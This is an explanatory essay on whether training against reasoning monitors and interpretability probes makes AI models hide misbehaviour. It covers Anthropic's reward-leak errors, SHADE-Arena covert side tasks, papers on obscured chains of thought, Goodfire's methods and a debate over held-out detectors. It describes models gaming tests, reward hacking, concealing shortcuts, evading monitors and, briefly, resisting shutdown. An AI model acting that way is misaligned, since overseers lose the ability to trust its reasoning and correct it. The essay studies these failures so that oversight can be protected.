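Redwood Research describes a way to check this at scale by altering only the reasoning in randomly chosen transcripts and seeing whether the reward changes. The check doesn't require knowing anyone's intentions, and it resembles the random-number test of selection pressure for probes.

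The share of exposed episodes is a poor measure of the size of the effect. A reward that strongly punishes certain thoughts in 0.2% of episodes could matter more than one that barely responds to the reasoning in 8%. Timing may also matter. Redwood Research thinks the first Opus 4.6 error could have affected behaviour despite its tiny share of episodes, because it came at the end of training, when little training remained to undo it.

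Reasoning text can also influence a model without entering any reward. Anthropic notes that some of Mythos Preview's fine-tuning data came from transcripts of earlier models, and that filters that could read the chain of thought had screened them. Such a filter determines which reasoning the new model learns to imitate. Mythos Preview also began its training as an assistant by imitating the reasoning of earlier Claude models, which had imitated still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. An incentive on one model's reasoning can therefore influence the reasoning of later models, even if their own rewards never depended on it.

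### Whether the exposure changed Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic said it did not know whether the error had significantly affected the model's reasoning, but thought it might have made the model better at keeping things out of its reasoning text. The company's test results are mixed.

In one test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved them just as well. If the exact wording had carried a hidden code, paraphrasing should have destroyed it. The test can't detect omissions, though, because a paraphrase leaves out whatever the original left out.

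A second test, SHADE-Arena, gives a model an ordinary task and a secret side task to complete without being noticed. On transcripts with long chains of thought, the rate of undetected success rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. On a similar test that Anthropic has not published, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Opus 4.6, depending on the setting. It was worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret through a long conversation, which no recent Claude model could do reliably.

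One would expect the rise on SHADE-Arena if exposure had taught the model to control its reasoning. But Mythos Preview was also far more capable than its predecessors, which alone could explain a rise of this size. To separate the two effects, one would need a copy of the model trained in the same way but without the leak, just as Wehner and Fritz needed a run without probes to measure drift.

By August, Anthropic had moved towards the first explanation. Mowshowitz reports that the company now believes the exposure substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview's reasoning, and cites the SHADE-Arena result. It found no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful. Faithful reasoning reflects what actually led to the answer, while monitorable reasoning only has to let a reader catch misbehaviour. Mowshowitz thinks the damage permanently reduces how much anyone can rely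 on the reasoning of these models and all later ones.

Redwood Research mainly criticizes what the errors reveal about Anthropic. It estimates that a few hours of work would have exposed the problem in the 4.6 models, and that a more systematic check taking a couple of person-weeks might have protected Mythos Preview. It grants that the company's safety case did not depend much on readable reasoning, so the direct harm was limited. It worries more that similar mistakes could invalidate safety tests of much more dangerous models.

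Even so, Redwood Research does not think the accidents explain most of the difference it sees between Claude and OpenAI's models. One of its researchers guesses that Claude's reasoning reveals considerably less than theirs, largely because of training pressure that arises without any bug. Claude sometimes reasons in its answer, where the reward is supposed to apply, and doesn't sharply distinguish reasoning from answers, so learning to write presentable answers may also make its reasoning more presentable. Anthropic mentions the same possibility in its update.

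### Training on the answer alone

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, shows that this pressure exists. In its experiments, models were trained only against monitors with no access to the reasoning, as OpenAI advises, but the reasoning could still stop showing bad behaviour that a monitor would otherwise have caught. The paper identifies two mechanisms.

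The first is generalisation. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to make its answers look safe may also start to make its reasoning look safe.

The second follows from the order in which a model writes. Each token depends on the ones before it, so safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking answer more likely. Training then rewards the reasoning for the answer that followed. If the reward R(y) depends only on the answer, the policy gradient is

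∇J = E[R(y) ∇log π(c)] + E[R(y) ∇log π(y | c)],

where π(c) is the probability of the reasoning and π(y | c) is the probability of the answer given that reasoning. The first part changes the reasoning even though the reward never reads it. (Both parts concern which text the model writes, not its activations on a given text.)

Suppose a model can take a shortcut that users would object to. Its reasoning discusses the shortcut half the time and omits it the other half. The output monitor rates the answer safe in 60% of cases when the reasoning discusses the shortcut and in 90% when it doesn't. If an answer rated safe earns 1 point and any other answer earns 0, the average reward is 0.75. With one adjustable logit for each kind of reasoning, the expected update is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.75) = +0.075 for omitting the shortcut and −0.075 for discussing it, so repeated updates train the model to stop mentioning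 the shortcut.

Fewer warnings in the model's reasoning would be harmless, or even good, if this led the model to take fewer shortcuts. But it is a loss if the model takes shortcuts just as often and only describes its work more smoothly. A monitor that reads only the reasoning can't distinguish the two cases, because it finds fewer warnings in both.

Training never uses the reasoning monitor's readings in this example, so the monitor exerts no selection pressure. It still becomes less accurate because the reasoning drifts, and unlike the drift that affects probes after routine fine-tuning, this drift is towards text that looks harmless. Even when developers keep a detector out of training, it can lose its value if they train on something correlated with what it reads.

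The paper proposes two mitigations, one for each mechanism, and reports that they improve the trade-off between monitorability and task performance compared with ordinary training. The effect is therefore not an inevitable result of training on outputs. Even so, the effect means that keeping the reasoning out of the reward code, as Anthropic had tried to do, would not have been enough to guarantee readable reasoning.

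### When rewards conflict

When training does put pressure on reasoning text, some models learn to obscure their reasoning and others stay readable. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, offer an explanation. They divide the reward into a part that depends only on the reasoning text, which favours certain words, and a part that depends only on the output, which favours whatever computation leads to a good result. In their account, the effect on the reasoning depends on whether those words can truthfully describe that computation.

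| Relation between the two rewards | Condition | Example | Predicted effect on monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| In conflict | Text that scores well cannot describe the computation that the output reward favours | Tests reward cheating, and a monitor penalises any mention of cheating | Falls |
| Orthogonal | Some text scores well and also describes the computation | A reward for reasoning in capital letters | Stays the same |
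| Aligned | Writing text that scores well makes the model compute better answers | A reward for logically sound steps | Improves |

The framework assumes that models reason transparently by default, at least on problems hard enough that they need to write down their steps. A reward for capital letters doesn't change this, since a model can still write in capitals that it plans to cheat. When a reward conflicts with transparent reasoning, the model has to give up either some reward or its transparency.

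Kaufmann and colleagues classified pairs of rewards in advance as conflicting, orthogonal or aligned, then trained models on them with both ordinary reinforcement learning and a version that works within the model's context. In one environment, the model had to follow a series of coin flips and report the final state. A length penalty conflicted with this task because the model adopted abbreviations that obscured what it was tracking. In the other, the model had to insert a backdoor into code, and a monitor checked for reasoning about the backdoor. Monitorability collapsed under the conflicting rewards and stayed high under the orthogonal and aligned ones.

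The length penalty is a useful example because it has nothing to do with catching misbehaviour. *Monitorability Is Trainable* likewise warns that training a model to compress its reasoning may remove information that a monitor needs, while keeping what the model needs to do the task.

Conflicting rewards were also considerably harder for models to optimise than the others. Some earlier experiments may therefore have failed to produce the expected obscure reasoning because the pressure was too weak or the training too short. The difficulty also suggests that brief accidental exposure will often have little effect. However, Anthropic's exposure was spread over many different tasks, and we cannot tell from two small environments how much pressure a model of that size would need.

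Applying the framework to Mythos Preview requires knowing what each leaky reward responded to, because the 8% figure does not separate rewards that aligned with the task from rewards that conflicted with it. A preference model that penalized confused reasoning might have been roughly aligned with a science problem. One that penalized admissions of guessing would have conflicted with an office task that the model could pass by guessing.

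The output-supervision study also shows that reasoning can become obscure even when it isn't rewarded. This complicates the framework's prediction that such reasoning should stay readable because the output reward has nothing to conflict with. The two findings are compatible if rewarding the answer also puts pressure on the reasoning, and that pressure acts like a reward on the reasoning itself. A developer who classifies only the rewards written into the program would then miss this effect.

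### How far the lessons apply to probes

A probe's score could leak into a reward as reasoning text can, for example if a program stored the score with each transcript and a grader read the whole record. The same check would reveal the leak, by changing the stored score but not the answer and seeing whether the reward changes. This accident is less likely with a probe's score, because transcripts contain the reasoning by default, while the score exists only if someone has run the probe.

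The distinction between aligned and conflicting rewards probably applies here too. Libon and colleagues' experiments involved no conflict, because nothing in the loss rewarded harmful answers. In *Steering RL Training* and its extension by Wong and colleagues, cheating earned points, and the probe penalty prevented it in some runs but not others. A conflict means that a model can gain reward by hiding, but whether it learns to hide also depends on how well the detector works and how long training lasts.

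A model samples its chain of thought as output, so in reinforcement learning the policy gradient directly raises or lowers the probability of each word. Activations have no such probability, so the update changes them only as a side effect. Output supervision may therefore reshape reasoning text more readily than activations, though neither paper on reasoning text compares the two. Activations change more readily when a developer fine-tunes through a probe, because the gradient then reaches them first.

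A model can also use a fact without writing it down, but only if its activations carry the fact in some form. Anthropic argues that a model can do only so much with unwritten information, because it has to handle that information within single passes through its layers, which rules out long chains of steps. Mythos Preview gained a little from meaningless filler such as "1 2 3" in place of reasoning, so some unwritten computation does take place. Concealment that takes only one or two steps could leave no trace in the text, while a probe might still find one in the activations.

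Refitting has no full equivalent for text because retraining a monitor cannot recover information that the text lacks. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in half its answers. If its reasoning mentions the shortcut in exactly those answers, the text carries one bit of information about the behaviour. If the reasoning reads the same whether or not the model takes the shortcut, the text carries none, and a monitor that sees only the reasoning can do no better than guess, however much its developers retrain it. A refitted probe may still separate the two cases. Reasoning that uses a private code falls between these extremes, since a retrained monitor could learn to read it, much as a refitted probe follows a rotated direction.

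Restoring information to the text means training the model again. *Monitorability Is Trainable* tests a method that increases the mutual information between the reasoning and the output, which measures how much one reveals about the other. The training doesn't use monitors' verdicts, because earlier attempts to use them as a reward had produced limited gains or gains specific to one monitor. High mutual information doesn't guarantee readable text, since a private code would score just as well, so the paper also evaluates the trained models with monitors that read ordinary language. Unlike refitting a probe, this training changes the model's weights and therefore the text that the monitors judge.

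## Proposed rules for where the line falls

Several people who accept the concern behind Mowshowitz's ban have proposed narrower rules for when developers may train on a model's internals. A dispute over the company Goodfire in February 2026 made their disagreements public.

### Goodfire's plan and its critics

That month Goodfire raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation and announced a new line of research called "intentional design". The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with Goodfire's technical leaders, presents this research as an addition to the usual work of reverse-engineering finished models. Chief scientist Thomas McGrath explains the plan in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026). Developers currently train a model, evaluate it, adjust the recipe and train again. McGrath wants them to see what a model is about to learn from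 each training example and choose which parts it should learn.

His example is a text that does arithmetic in pirate language. Training on many such texts improves a model's arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate. To separate the two, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many "features", each with its own direction and a label such as "pirate speech". For feature i, the company computes

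A_i = average over tokens t of a_i(t) · (d_i·g_t),

where d_i is the feature's direction, a_i(t) is how active the feature is at token t, and g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations there. A value far from zero suggests that training on the text would change the feature considerably.

McGrath says that deleting the pirate-speech direction from the gradient eventually fails to prevent the speech. If the gradient is (3, 4) and the pirate direction is (1, 0), the update would use (0, 4). Pirate speech still lowers the loss on those texts, so the model learns another way to represent it. Goodfire therefore looks for methods that are "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation is the procedure that computes gradients). It draws partly on preventative steering, which adds the direction of an unwanted trait to the activations during training, so that training pushes the weights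 less toward producing the trait themselves.

Intentional design exerts selection pressure even if no probe score enters the loss, because replacing the feature labels with random ones would produce a different model. Critics argued that the method is safe only if the labels cover everything the model learns, since the pressure otherwise shifts to whatever the labels leave out. Some also saw the slow cycle of training and checking as a safeguard, because it doesn't optimise the model's internals at every step to look good.

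McGrath accepts that naive training against a probe teaches a model to evade it, but cites Goodfire's frozen-copy reward as evidence that fairly simple changes can prevent this. He also acknowledges "a real tension" between using interpretability in training and using it to audit the result. He suggests training with tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, and auditing with tools that need more, such as activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A thorough audit has to happen only once before release, so the compute it needs matters less. He calls all such solutions hypothetical and wants extensive tests before anyone uses them near a frontier training run.

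Neel Nanda, whom Goodfire thanks for comments on its essay, answered the critics in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). A reader replied that the critics objected to Goodfire selling such methods to the leading AI companies, which would use up the tools needed to test those companies' models. Nanda doubted that Goodfire planned this, since the companies could probably rediscover the methods for less than Goodfire would need to charge. The reader still couldn't see how else Goodfire would make enough profit to justify its valuation.

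### Five proposed rules

The strictest of the five rules is Mowshowitz's ban on any training use of internals. Byrnes accepts the ban for ordinary language models, but *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* would allow an exception if researchers understood models so well that no problematic thought could go undetected, which he considers unlikely. The alignment researcher John Wentworth goes further. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, he objects even to training on ratings of a model's outputs, because this also rewards bad behaviour that looks good.

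The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposes instead that developers must keep some measure of alignment, and anything remotely similar to it, out of training. This rule gives internals no special status, so a developer could train against probes and reserve the chain of thought for audits, or do the reverse. Kokotajlo adds that developers can reward either a good process or a good outcome in reasoning text but should not mix the two, since that can create the conflicting rewards discussed in the previous section.

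A view put forward in July 2026 ties the risk to how well the tool captures what a model's plans depend on. If a model can represent its plans differently without thinking any less well, training against a probe will probably teach it to do so. If the tool measures something the plan cannot work without, avoiding detection also spoils the plan. The risk also depends on how strong the incentive is. A linear probe would be a poor defence against a model that resists shutdown because staying on helps it achieve almost any goal. A tool that captured the deep structure of the model's thinking might safely correct an inessential bad habit early in training. On this view, anyone who trains on a probe should first explain why the probe's features are harder to change than the misbehaviour, and hardly anyone could do so today.

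Nanda considers the question empirical. All training optimises a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the behaviour developers want. By convention, developers may train on outputs but not on reasoning text or internals. He calls the ban on internals an "isolated demand for rigor", meaning a standard applied to one practice but not to comparable ones. Wentworth avoids this charge because he also objects to training on outputs. Nanda sees a potential benefit in training on internals, since they might reveal whether a model behaved well for the right reasons or only because it knew someone was watching. He guesses that the harm to audits depends on the target, and that training a model to write less cluttered code should do less harm than training it against deception.

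A commenter in the same discussion points out that developers have long trained against something like a probe. A typical reward model is a language model with a linear layer on its final activations, and training against it doesn't seem to have badly harmed interpretability. But a reward model is usually a separate network that stays fixed during reinforcement learning, so the precedent supports Goodfire's use of a frozen copy more than it supports a probe that reads the model being trained.

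The fifth proposal allows training on interpretability tools if the developer keeps the version of the model from before that training. The developer would run safety evaluations on the old version, publish it as widely as the new one, and trust the new one no more than the old. It would also do no capability training on the new model during or after this stage. The reasoning draws on natural selection: one cull removes visible bad behaviour, but alternating culls with further training lets hidden bad behaviour multiply, as in the earlier example of repeated filtering.

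### The rules applied to three hard cases

The table applies each rule to Goodfire's reward from a frozen copy, training against a probe refitted every 100 steps, and training one candidate after another until a probe clears one for release.

| Rule | Frozen-copy reward | Probe refitted every 100 steps | Repeated release decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training use | Forbidden | Forbidden | Outside the wording, but Mowshowitz's broad reading counts it as some of the same pressure |
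| Keep a dissimilar measure out | Allowed if the audit uses a different kind of evidence | Allowed if the audit doesn't depend on similar probes | Allowed if another measure plays no part in the choice |
| Tool must capture what matters | Depends on how easily false text can look true to the copy | Depends on whether hiding would cost the model performance | Depends on how often bad candidates pass |
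| Test empirically | Worth researching, and less worrying without a gradient through the probe | Worth researching, but more worrying | Measure how reliability changes as candidates accumulate |
| Evaluate and publish the earlier version | Allowed as the last stage of training | Allowed as the last stage of training | No single earlier version exists |

Freezing the copy matters less under most of these rules than Goodfire's account suggests. Kokotajlo's rule depends on what evidence remains after training. Goodfire evaluated its model with Gemini, which had also supplied the probes' training labels, so the evaluation is probably too similar to the training signal to count. The checks that Goodfire's researchers made by hand are better evidence. The fifth rule would have missed a fault in Goodfire's student, which almost never defended true claims that the probe had wrongly flagged. The student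 learned this in training, so testing the original model couldn't have revealed it.

The rules disagree most about refitting. A refitted probe follows the model's changing representations, which should count in its favour if the risk depends on how well the probe captures the property. Nanda worries about refitting for the same reason, because it blocks the easy ways to escape detection and leaves only those that defeat every probe. A reader challenged him by arguing that training on the probe's signal could have three results: the model improves, it changes its activations in a way a new probe can follow, or it changes them so that new probes fail. The reader asked why someone who accepts this gamble once should refuse it after seeing the second result. Nanda replied that repeated refitting puts much more pressure on "the property of being probeable".

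Both points can be right. Suppose that in each 100-step interval the model has a 9% chance of improving, a 1% chance of becoming unreadable and a 90% chance of shifting in a way that a new probe can follow. If the developer stops after one interval, the risk of an unreadable model is 1%. If the developer keeps refitting until the model either improves or becomes unreadable, the risk is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.09) = 10%,

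and the chance of improvement rises from 9% to 90%. Each gamble has the same odds, but the developer takes more of them. If the pressure also makes unreadability more likely with each refit, as Nanda expects, the total risk is higher still.

The repeated release decision reveals a problem with the broad version of the ban, because protecting a detector achieves nothing if developers may never act on its readings. MacDermott's calculation shows how much a single use of the detector can help when candidates come from fresh recipes. Kokotajlo's rule fits that use well because the probe is held out of training. But once the developer adjusts a failed recipe and tests the result with the same probe, the probe starts to guide training, and the rule doesn't specify how many adjustments are too many. Developers could avoid this problem by saving a second detector for the final candidate, provided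 they don't adjust the recipe again if that candidate fails.

### Schoen and Nanda on the burden of proof

Bronson Schoen rejects the charge of an isolated demand for rigour. He wants to keep a held-out detector, and he thinks training on internals removes the last place to put one. If developers train on behaviour, they can still examine its earlier causes, first the reasoning text and then the activations. If they train against the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, the obvious possibility is that the activations now hide it, and there is no earlier cause left to examine.

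Schoen expects companies to use any helpful method until someone proves it harmful, and he cites training on reasoning text as the precedent. In his account, Anthropic originally did this, and OpenAI had to write a paper arguing that it leads models to hide things. He says OpenAI still trains on reasoning in "deliberative alignment", a method that teaches models to reason about safety rules, without showing that this avoids the problem. He fears companies will also adopt a method that seems to stop reward hacking by training against an internal detector, when no uncompromised detector remains to check whether it worked.

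Nanda answers that "held out detector" covers many interpretability tools, including linear probes, non-linear probes, activation oracles and probes for other concepts, and that breaking one does not necessarily break the rest. He also thinks it was not obvious in advance that training on outputs and training on reasoning text would do different amounts of damage, since the model writes both. Researchers had to learn this by experiment, and he wants similar experiments on internals.

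Nanda puts the burden of proof on critics. He thinks outsiders could easily test for hiding, but critics would have to show both that it occurs and either that the method has failed at its job and only broken the tests, or that the tool it breaks is useful and important. Schoen's standard instead requires the company to show that a trustworthy detector survived.

How quickly companies could adopt these methods affects how much time outsiders have. Nanda first argued that changing a frontier company's training system is so hard that nobody would do it soon without large gains. Another participant estimated that the changes would take a few days. Nanda then conceded that using a probe's score as a reward would be only "fairly annoying", though he still expected companies to resist the added complexity.

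### How often detectors fail together

Schoen's argument is strongest if all tools that read activations fail together, while Nanda's is strongest if they mostly fail separately. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* likewise argues that being held out is a matter of degree, which depends on how strongly a detector's failures correlate with those of the detectors used in training.

Suppose two detectors each miss a share m of bad answers, and φ is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always miss the same answers). The chance that the second detector misses an answer the first has missed is

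m + φ(1 − m).

If two detectors each miss 20% of cases and φ is the correlation between their misses, the second misses 20% of what escapes the first when φ is 0, 40% when φ is 0.25 and 76% when φ is 0.7. Tested alone, the second detector looks equally good at all three values, but when φ is 0.7 it is a poor check on a model trained against the first.

This correlation describes behaviour that exists before training. Training may also produce new forms of bad behaviour that defeat both detectors. To measure that, researchers could train one model against a probe and another without it, then have independent judges find bad answers from both. Suppose the training probe's detection rate is 60 percentage points lower on the first model than on the second, and an activation oracle's is 6 points lower. The oracle's drop is then about a tenth of the probe's. Wehner and Fritz's toxicity experiment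 was a small version of this test, but all its held-out detectors were linear probes.

Goodfire concedes that its tools may be less diverse than they look, because the most successful ones share an assumption about how models represent information. A model could represent something in a form that none of them can recover. McGrath is more hopeful about activation oracles because they can express more complicated relationships. Nanda says nobody knows how probe training affects activation oracles.

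Using diverse detectors might also help during training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to get past either of two monitors but couldn't use its reasoning to get past both together. The essay suggests that with enough variety, developers might train against every detector they have, though it grants that holding some out may be very important. Kokotajlo's rule would forbid training against all of them. Even if such training worked, the developer would have no independent way to confirm it.

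The participants also disagree about whether the training method affects how widely the damage spreads. In the discussion below Nanda's post, one commenter guesses that reinforcement learning is worse than training with a gradient through the probe, because the gradient mostly defeats that particular probe, while training on a reward produces evasion that also works against others. Nanda is less concerned about rewards. Researchers could test this by training one model with each method against the same probe, until the probe misses equally many bad answers from both. The better method is the one that leaves the held-out detectors more accurate.

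### Whether held-out probes are worth protecting yet

Protecting a detector is worthwhile only if an auditor could learn something from it. Nanda says he trusts no existing lie detector. He considers Anthropic's use of interpretability in its system cards experimental and thinks the company's safety conclusions do not depend on it. He regards misuse probes as the only important use of internals that is proven. If he is right, auditors would lose little if models were trained against today's deception probes.

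His opponents care more about the audits that future interpretability might make possible. But training against a probe changes only that model and those built from it, and the method of fitting probes stays the same. A developer who starts a new model from scratch therefore loses less than one who keeps building on the same weights, although training data written by the old model could still pass on some of the effect.

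An audit contest could measure how much probes help auditors. Researchers would plant known flaws in 100 models and give two teams the same time to find them, one with only behavioural tests and the other with probes as well. If the first team finds 60 flaws and the second finds 63, the probes add little worth protecting. If the second finds 85, auditors would miss many more flaws if training spoiled the probes. Researchers could then train the models against one of the probes and repeat the contest to see how much of that advantage remains. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so the contest would probably overstate how well auditors can find flaws in real models.

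### How much evidence of safety is enough

Researchers can't settle by experiment who should bear the burden of proof, but the choice affects what counts as a satisfactory experiment. Suppose a held-out probe catches 80% of bad answers before training and 70% afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop with a conventional significance test, researchers need about 290 bad answers from each version of the model. With only 30 from each, they would miss the drop about 85% of the time.

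The small study probably won't find a significant drop, so the company can continue if critics have to prove harm. If the company has to show that the detector still works, that study won't be enough. The company would have to say in advance how large a loss it would accept, then collect enough bad answers to rule out a larger one. It is also better placed to run this test than outsiders, who can try the method on open models but can't fit probes to the company's own model before and after training.
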